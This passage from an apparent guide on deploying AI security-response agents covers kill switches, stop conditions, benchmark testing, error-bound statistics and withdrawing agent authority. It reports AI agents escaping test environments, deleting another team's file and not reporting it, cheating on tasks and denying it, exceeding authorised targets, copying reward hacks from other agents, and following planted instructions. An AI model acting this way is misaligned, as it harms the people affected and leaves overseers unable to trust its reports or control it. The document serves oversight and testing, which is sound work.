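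The link to AI is indirect. AI tools are finding more flaws, and organisations are hurrying to fix them before attackers can use them. Banks give a similar explanation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. A rushed patch can fail whoever found the flaw, so this doesn't make AI the cause of the NSA outage. In DiMolfetta (2026), *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, former security officials say more generally that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

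Deciding whether to remove a faulty patch also means comparing losses. Suppose a patch makes some payments fail, at a cost of $5,000 an hour, and the supplier needs eight hours to correct it. Keeping the patch costs $40,000. Removing it ends the failures at once but reopens the security hole for eight hours. If there is a 10% chance that an attacker uses the hole in that time and does $1 million of damage, removal costs $100,000 on average. The company should therefore keep the faulty patch. Removing it would be cheaper only if the chance of an attack were below 4%.

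The company can often do better by adding a temporary protection when it removes the patch. Suppose it blocks the server's connections to unfamiliar addresses until the correction arrives. If the block prevents 80% of the expected damage, leaving $20,000, and costs $5,000 in lost business, the total expected cost is $25,000. An agent that automatically rolled back any patch that caused errors would remove the patch without adding the block. A rule for automatic patching should therefore name a temporary protection for the agent to put in place before it removes a security fix, and require a human decision if none is available.

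The chance of an attack is the least reliable number in this calculation. It can rise within hours if somebody publishes a working attack method, so the agent should repeat the comparison when that happens.

### Stopping the response agent

An operator who sees the agent isolating the wrong machines needs a way to stop it immediately. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are the most relevant official guidance, though they cover much more than response agents. They followed a summer in which AI models from several companies escaped test environments and broke into outside systems. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which they call "super intelligence" agents, but say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

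Several of the practices suit response agents. An organisation should decide in advance how it will respond to defined scenarios, build software that enforces those responses automatically, hold drills, and have a way to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. It should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so its means of stopping an agent has to work even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop.

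No single control stops everything:

| Control | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the language model | New decisions | Commands already sent to other software |
| Block the agent's tool calls | New commands through the monitored connection | Jobs already running, and any direct connection |
| Cancel the queue | Delayed actions and retries | Actions already under way |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | New logins | Sessions that haven't expired, and other credentials the agent has found |

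CrowdStrike (2026) offers an "AI Kill Switch" that controls access to AI models. That could stop an agent from choosing further actions, but a company would still need to cancel whatever the agent had already scheduled in its orchestration software. Revoking only the credentials an agent was given can also leave it with access. The agent at PocketOS, for example, used a token it had found on disk. A company therefore has to search its logs for every account and key the agent used or created.

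*AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports a NewCore survey in which most companies couldn't revoke an AI agent's access in one step, because agents used borrowed identities and lacked owners. If an agent works through an employee's account, cutting off the agent also cuts off the employee. A response agent and its undo tool should each have their own account. Otherwise, revoking the agent's access could also disable the tool that reverses its mistakes.

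The order of the steps matters:

1. Block new commands at a point outside the agent, and stop any helper agents it has started.
2. Cancel queued actions, including those in other software.
3. List the actions under way. Let one finish if stopping halfway would be worse.
4. Revoke the credentials and end the open sessions.
5. Give a named person control of every restriction that is still in force.

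The third step matters for actions like AWS's isolation script, which can leave a server more exposed if it stops halfway. If the action is doing serious damage, such as deleting files, the operator should stop it at once, even if that leaves the change half-finished.

Suppose an analyst stops the agent at 2:40 a.m. Maria's account is suspended, the agent has been renewing her laptop's isolation every hour, and a block on the payment server is due to start at 2:43. If the analyst only cuts off the language model, the block will still start. The laptop's isolation will also expire with no agent to renew it, and the laptop will rejoin the network, possibly with the attacker still on it. The handover therefore has to list each restriction, when it ends, how to undo it and what evidence led to it. Software should produce this list from the action log instead of relying on the agent, which the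 analyst has just stopped for being unreliable.

Companies also need to decide who can order a stop. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the October guidance asks executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. It seems better to let the on-call analyst pause a response agent alone and to require an executive's approval only for the restart, because the agent could isolate another hundred laptops in the time it takes to reach an executive. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, says in Security Magazine that the people who decide to shut down a network need clear authority and political protection. An analyst who expects to be blamed for stopping the agent will probably wait too long.

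Some conditions should stop the agent automatically. Johnson reports that the guidance warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent, although METR's president told Congress that leading AI companies had come to depend on them almost entirely. A response agent makes far fewer changes than those companies' test systems produce records, so software can do much of the monitoring with simple counts. It could stop the agent when the agent reaches its cap, when two undos fail in a row, or when the agent loses contact with the recovery tools. An attacker may try to trigger the stop, so the software should alert the on-call analyst at the same time and leave existing containment in place.

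A company also shouldn't take its conditions for stopping an agent directly from the October definitions. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise its operator's limits. Under a footnote, actions that result from planted text count as instructed, because an attacker directed them. An agent that isolated the payment server after reading a forged log entry would therefore fall outside the definition, and so would one that made a mistake within its permissions. The operator needs to stop the agent in both cases. NIST has proposed separate work on attacks against AI systems and on AI misuse and malfunctions, which may eventually cover these cases.

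Poor records can make a stop much more disruptive than necessary. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't establish how far an AI incident has spread may end up suspending whole systems. If the company can't tell which of 300 recent changes came from the agent, it may have to freeze all of them, including an engineer's urgent repair. Giving the agent a separate account makes its changes much easier to identify.

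An agent that blocks a range of internet addresses could also cut off customers who have no idea why. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, argues that the October practices leave victims exposed. The practices do include a channel for outsiders to report incidents and a step for coordinating with affected parties, but the channel helps a blocked customer only if someone on the night shift reads the report and can lift the block.

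NIST, NSA and CISA want an agent's operator to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. For a response agent, that includes checking its stored memory. If planted text led the agent to isolate the payment server, and its memory still contains a note about the supposed attack, it may isolate the server again within minutes of restarting.

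## Testing a response agent and widening or withdrawing its authority

A company needs evidence of how a response agent behaves before letting it act alone or restarting it after a stop. It can get most of that evidence without risking a live system by testing the agent on old incidents first and live ones last. It needs separate evidence for each class of action, just as it needs separate permissions.

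### Six measures

Suppose a company tries an agent for a month on 1,000 alerts, 60 of which are real attacks. The agent isolates 57 laptops, each for a different alert, and the testers run 40 practice rollbacks.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the agent's actions that concern a real incident | 54 of 57, or 95% |
| Missed incidents | Share of real incidents on which the agent took no action | 6 of 60, or 10% |
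| Harmful-action rate | Share of actions that do more damage than the company has agreed to accept | 1 of 57, or 2% |
| Time to contain | From the attacker's first recorded activity until a check shows that access has ended | Median 6 minutes |
| Rollback success | Share of undos that restore the earlier state and keep everyone else's later work | 38 of 40, or 95% |
| Time to restore | From the mistaken action until the user can work again | Median 50 minutes |

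An agent can have nearly perfect precision if it acts only on the most obvious attacks, so precision means little without the share of incidents it missed. That share is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the attacks. Checking a weekly sample of closed alerts gives only a rough upper limit. If an analyst checks 300 and finds no attacks, the share of attacks among all closed alerts is probably below 1%, but an agent that closed 10,000 alerts that month could still have missed up to 100 attacks.

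The harmful-action rate depends on what counts as harm. Agentra's test, for example, counted only irreversible actions taken too early. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and grades their severity. About 41% describe no real damage and 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm. These are unverified posts that an AI model sorted, so they can't show how often agents fail, but they suggest that two agents with the same number of errors could do very different amounts of damage.

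Average times can also mislead if they leave out failures, because an agent that gave up on the hard cases would look fast. *SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026), a benchmark for agents that repair cloud services, counts every run that reaches the 30-minute limit as 30 minutes.

### Replaying past incidents

In the easiest test to run, a company gives the agent the records that were available when an old alert came in, and asks it what happened and what it would do. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, builds each case from the known cause and a snapshot of the signals from that time. It tests its agent on many kinds of incident together, because a change that improves one kind of investigation may break another. A company can repeat the whole set overnight whenever it changes the agent.

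The agent must not be able to look up the answer during a test. NIST found three instances in which GPT-5, a 2025 model, solved a security challenge with a solution it had found online. A company's records can also leak answers, through a closed ticket, a report written after the incident or a detection rule added because of it. Testers should therefore remove everything from after the alert.

The scoring should penalise an agent for naming healthy components as causes. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) does this with 59 recorded failures of cloud systems. An agent scores zero if it misses any real cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its named components that were real causes, so an agent that names both real causes and two healthy components gets 50%. In May 2026 the best model scored 47%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed a best score of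 56.2%, from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Longer investigations didn't reliably improve scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Models that investigated longer tended to add symptoms to their list of causes. A response agent that made this mistake would isolate machines that were affected by the attack but weren't its source.

Replaying a recorded incident can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently from the analyst. If the agent would have suspended an account at 2:20 a.m. but the analyst did so at 3:00, the records from those 40 minutes still show a thief with access. The agent also can't run new checks on a recorded system, and Clark and colleagues consider running them a large part of the skill.

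### Comparing recommendations with analysts' decisions

In the next stage, often called shadow mode, the agent reads live alerts and recommends actions but can't carry them out, while analysts handle the same alerts as usual. This gives the company its first estimate of the agent's precision on the company's own current alerts, and a wrong recommendation does no damage unless someone follows it.

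The analysts should decide before they see the recommendation, since Bono's trial showed how a wrong "harmless" verdict can sway them.

The rate of agreement between agent and analyst is a poor measure. If 5.8% of alerts are genuine, as in the earlier example, an agent that calls every alert harmless will agree with a perfect analyst 94% of the time. Analysts also make mistakes, so someone should review the disagreements a week or two later, when more evidence is available. They should also review a sample of the agreements, because the company would otherwise count a shared mistake as a success.

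Shadow mode doesn't test whether the agent has the right permissions, whether its actions work or whether anyone can undo them. A company can begin to test some of these by letting the agent prepare actions for approval. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) walks through a simulated outage in which an agent helps an engineer in this way, from the first alert to the written review.

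### Trials in a simulated network

A simulated network lets the agent carry out a whole response, including destructive mistakes, without harming customers. The most developed simulations come from reliability work and include AIOpsLab and ITBench, the benchmarks used to test STRATUS. Clark and colleagues found weaknesses in both. The programs that cause the faults run where an agent can find them and switch them off. In six of ITBench's 36 scenarios, the fault comes from a tool that only imitates symptoms, so the only real fix is to stop the tool.

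SREGym hides its fault-injection programs from the agent and checks the state of the live system instead of relying on alerts. Its 90 problems include failing hardware and several faults at once. The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades with nine yes-or-no questions, and then a repair, which ordinary software checks. The model's verdicts matched a human expert's on 95% of a sample of 100.

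Clark and colleagues ran each problem three times in a quiet system and three times with "noise", meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault. The first figure in each cell is for the quiet system and the second is with noise:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
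| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the fault in 78.5% of runs on the quiet system, but it both diagnosed the fault correctly and repaired it in only 54.8%. So about 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent detected a symptom and applied a fix that usually works. In other runs it detected that the fault remained and tried again. It averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

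A repair that works despite a wrong diagnosis is welcome when a web service is down, but after an intrusion it may leave the attacker with access. In security trials, a company should therefore count a response as successful only if both the diagnosis and the repair are right. By that standard, the best agent on SREGym succeeded in about six runs out of ten. Claude Code failed to repair 16% of the faults it had diagnosed correctly.

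Noise lowered every agent's rate of correct diagnosis. Clark and colleagues report that the agents took the first plausible anomaly to be the fault, and sometimes ignored evidence of the real cause because it didn't fit that diagnosis. Noise also cut STRATUS's repair rate by 17 percentage points, while Claude Code's barely changed. This may be because STRATUS uses alerts and health checks to decide whether to undo a repair, so a passing disturbance could lead it to undo a repair that had worked. Clark and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but the possibility is a reason to test any automatic undo in a busy system.

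Familiar problems also inflated the agents' scores. On problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, Claude Code got both parts right in 60.8% of quiet runs, compared with 28.2% on the new types of failure. STRATUS fell from 63.7% to 17.9%. Only 13 problems were new, so the exact figures are uncertain. In one of them, a disk was failing intermittently, and no run of either agent proposed checking it.

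These results come from early 2026 models, and newer ones would probably do better, as they have on ITBench-AA. A company also needs tests that these benchmarks leave out. *Incident-Arena* (2026) runs real business software, including an online shop, and requires repairs to be safe and lasting. *HarnessRisk* (2026) has 128 cases, each with a legitimate task and hostile instructions planted in the material the agent reads. Twenty-one of these cases concern recovery from an incident, including rollback, replacing credentials and preserving evidence.

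Planted text doesn't react to the agent's moves, so the company should also hire people to attack its simulated network and change tactics when the agent responds. Like SENTINEL-RL's simulation, the simulated network will still lack any dependency that nobody remembered to copy.

### Checking success without the agent's report

Some agents cheat to meet a task's measurable goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A response agent could similarly clear an alert by switching off the detector.

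The test, from the security company Gray Swan, gives each model 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which it cheats. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the ranking mean little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance.

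Gemini 3.8 Flash also had the third-best diagnosis score on ITBench-AA, at 52.5%, so a company that chose its model by that score could end up with the one that cheats most. Choosing by the cheating rate alone would also be a mistake, because Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting planted instructions, which matters a great deal for an agent that reads phishing emails.

The rates don't predict how often a response agent will cheat at work, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios to offer shortcuts. But even a rate of 0.8% would mean eight cases in a thousand, and asking the agent whether it cheated won't reliably reveal them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

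So the software that scores a trial should check the affected systems directly, and the agent should have no access to that software. If the agent reports that it has locked a thief out, the scorer tries the stolen password. The scorer should also check that the detectors are still running and that nothing outside the task has changed. A scorer that measured only free space would have passed the agent that deleted the file.

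### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent isolates *n* laptops without a mistake. If its true error rate is *e* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *e* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the error rate. With 300 clean actions, the bound is 1%. An agent that was wrong 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error (0.99³⁰⁰). The true rate may be much lower, but the record can't show that.

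| Clean actions | Upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at five a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 6 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 14 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 11½ years |

A single mistake in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Few companies can wait the 11 years that the last row requires, and a payment server might need an emergency shutdown only once in several years. For rare and costly actions, live experience will never provide enough cases, so the evidence must come mainly from simulation, which has its own faults.

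The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, which security cases often aren't. If the 300 isolations came from 30 attacks, and the agent would always be right or wrong about a whole attack at once, the company effectively has 30 cases and the bound is 10%. As an extreme example, if a detection rule works well until an update breaks it, its first 10,000 correct decisions are no evidence that it will work after the update.

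Agents that share notes can also copy each other's bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In a separate experiment, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". If ten copies of a response agent write to a common file of past cases, their track records aren't ten independent samples, and one bad entry could affect all ten agents.

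Attackers make the problem worse because they can choose the cases. The agent may be wrong in only one ordinary case in a thousand, but an attacker who finds that case can keep repeating it. The 3/*n* bound applies only to incidents like those in the test, so it has to be recalculated when attackers change their methods.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. A September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on whether the model knew it was being tested. A company can make its simulation harder to recognise by using real machine names and ordinary traffic, but it can't be sure the model won't recognise it.

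### Rollback drills

A company whose agent is usually right will rarely need to undo anything, so it has to practise on purpose. A drill for laptop isolation might go as follows:

1. The testers plant harmless activity that leads the agent to isolate a spare laptop. They don't tell the night shift.
2. While the laptop is offline, a colleague changes a setting that the undo should leave alone.
3. The testers record when someone notices the mistake, when someone orders the undo and when the laptop works again.
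4. They compare the laptop with its saved record and check that the colleague's change is still there.

Later drills can add complications, such as a failed chat system, a laptop that is switched off or an agent that someone has just stopped. These drills are best run without real customers' systems.

The separate times matter more than the total. If the night shift takes 45 minutes to notice and the release takes one minute, a faster release tool will save less than a minute. An automatic message to the laptop owner's phone might save half an hour.

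The drills also help estimate how often an undo fails, which is needed to compare losses. The earlier example assumed that the payment server fails to come back after 2% of restarts, at a cost of $1 million. A company that has practised the restart 20 times without a failure can claim only that the failure rate is probably below 15%. At 15%, *C* is $80,000 + $150,000 = $230,000, and the break-even probability rises from 67% to about 82%. Supporting the 2% figure would take 150 drills without a failure. Automated drills on a copy of the server could reach that number in a few days, but the results would apply only if the copy fails in the same ways as the original.

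### Live action on a few assets, then on more

The first live actions should be easy to undo and affect people who can cope with a mistake. The company might let the agent isolate the IT department's 50 laptops during office hours, with no more than three offline at once. This is the first real test of the agent's permissions, the help desk and how employees react. It can also expose conflicts with other software. Microsoft warns that when its automatic response suspends an account during an attack, a script that regularly makes sure all active employees have working accounts could re-enable it. A simulation that left out the script would miss this conflict.

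Fifty laptops will produce very little evidence about precision. If a company with 5,000 laptops has five isolations a week, these 50 will average about one every 20 weeks. Three months without an isolation would mainly show that nobody had attacked the IT department, so the testers should stage attacks and false alarms on these laptops.

The company can then widen the agent's authority in small steps, first to more laptops, then to nights, then to another action such as suspending accounts. If it changes two things at once and errors increase, it won't know which change caused them. It could also leave a random tenth of the laptops under the approval tier for a while. Comparing the two groups would show how much time the agent saves and whether that prevents any damage, which precision alone doesn't measure.

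### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption is the best-documented system of this kind in wide use. It first combines signals from laptops, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident. It then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker is using to spread the attack and contains them, for example by blocking a device's traffic or disabling an account.

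Microsoft tests new detectors in roughly the same order as the stages above. It runs them in audit mode before broad release, then gradually deploys those that meet its quality requirements, and its experts continue to review what the detectors do. Customers can undo every automatic action, in addition to having the time limit on isolation and the exclusions described earlier. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* shows how an operator releases a device or re-enables a user from the incident page.

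Microsoft's "semi" automation level is easy to misread because attack disruption still acts without approval at that level. To exclude a group of devices from attack disruption, an administrator has to choose "no automated response". A company that believes these actions require approval should test this with a drill.

Microsoft states, based on production data, that its containment precision is at least 99%, which allows up to ten wrong actions in every thousand. Ten needless laptop isolations at $200 each would cost $2,000, while ten needless shutdowns of the payment server described earlier would cost $1 million. A company therefore can't judge from the percentage alone whether the errors are acceptable.

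Microsoft's precision figure also excludes missed attacks. If 400 attacks took place and the system acted 100 times, correctly in 99 cases, its precision would be 99% even though it had missed 301 attacks. Microsoft's system may well do much better than that, but the precision figure doesn't show whether it does.

Microsoft classifies each detector hit as true or false, so one false hit that led the system to contain 30 devices might count as a single error. The classification relies on Microsoft's experts and its own machine learning, and an attack or false alarm that fools both would be misclassified. A customer can check the results by reviewing its own contained devices, but it would need about 300 cases without an error to confirm the 99% figure.

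Microsoft's record is also only indirect evidence about response agents built on large language models. Its system uses a set of purpose-built models, including decision trees and small language models, and chooses from a short list of containment actions rather than planning an open-ended repair. That restriction is probably one reason it can reach 99%, which is a good argument for giving a more flexible agent an equally short list.

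Blackpoint Cyber's product is closer to a response agent in the sense used here. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports that the agent, generally available since July, contains "high-confidence" threats to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts by itself. Limiting the agent to accounts makes sense for the same reasons as in the sample policy. "High-confidence" could mean a precision of 90% or 99.9%. A buyer should ask for the precision, the share of attacks missed and the time it takes to restore a wrongly suspended user, then run the agent in shadow mode whatever the answers are.

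### When to withdraw authority

An agent's permissions should depend on evidence that is still valid, so the company needs to decide in advance which events end them:

| Event | What changes at once | What restores the authority |
|---|---|---|
| A rollback fails | Every action that relies on the same undo needs approval | A known cause, a repair and 60 clean drills |
| The model, its instructions or its tools change | The agent only recommends | The full replay set, simulated trials and a period in shadow mode |
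| The company adds a new kind of system | The agent may not act on it | Every stage, for that system |
| Precision drops | The actions affected need approval | An explanation of the errors and a new estimate |

A failed rollback calls for the quickest reaction, even if the original action was right, because the agent was allowed to act without approval on the grounds that its actions could be undone. Sixty rollback drills without a failure would support a failure rate below 5%, which may be low enough for a laptop but isn't for the payment server.

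Changing the model can greatly alter an agent's behaviour. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond an authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. In Gray Swan's tests, the cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Both changes were improvements, but the next may not be, and a model that improves on one test may get worse on another. A company should ask its supplier not to switch models without notice, and keep the old version available until the new one has passed testing.

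In SREGym, agents that did well on familiar faults often failed on unfamiliar ones, which is a good reason to start testing again for a new kind of system. For example, a company that buys a competitor may inherit a thousand machines that the agent has never dealt with. These may appear in the inventory as ordinary laptops but use different isolation software.

A drop in precision is harder to recognise because even a good agent makes occasional mistakes. Suppose the company expects 99% precision, reviews the agent's isolations in blocks of 100, and withdraws permission after four or more errors in a block. An agent that is still 99% precise has about a 2% chance of losing permission through bad luck in a given block. That chance rises to about 74% if precision has fallen to 95%, and at 90% the agent would almost certainly lose permission.

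At five isolations a week, though, a block takes 20 weeks to fill, so the company also needs a faster trigger, such as two wrong isolations from the same detection rule in one day. Five errors in a block are reason to step in because something has changed and the same cause could produce 5,000 more, even though 95% precision is still far above the laptop's break-even probability.

Withdrawing authority also carries a risk. If isolation moves to the approval tier at 3 a.m. and nobody is awake to approve it, an attacker has until morning to act. An attacker who knew the rule could trigger the withdrawal by setting off two false alarms. As with an automatic stop, existing containment should stay in place and the software should alert an analyst. The company can also let the agent continue isolating one or two laptops at a time.
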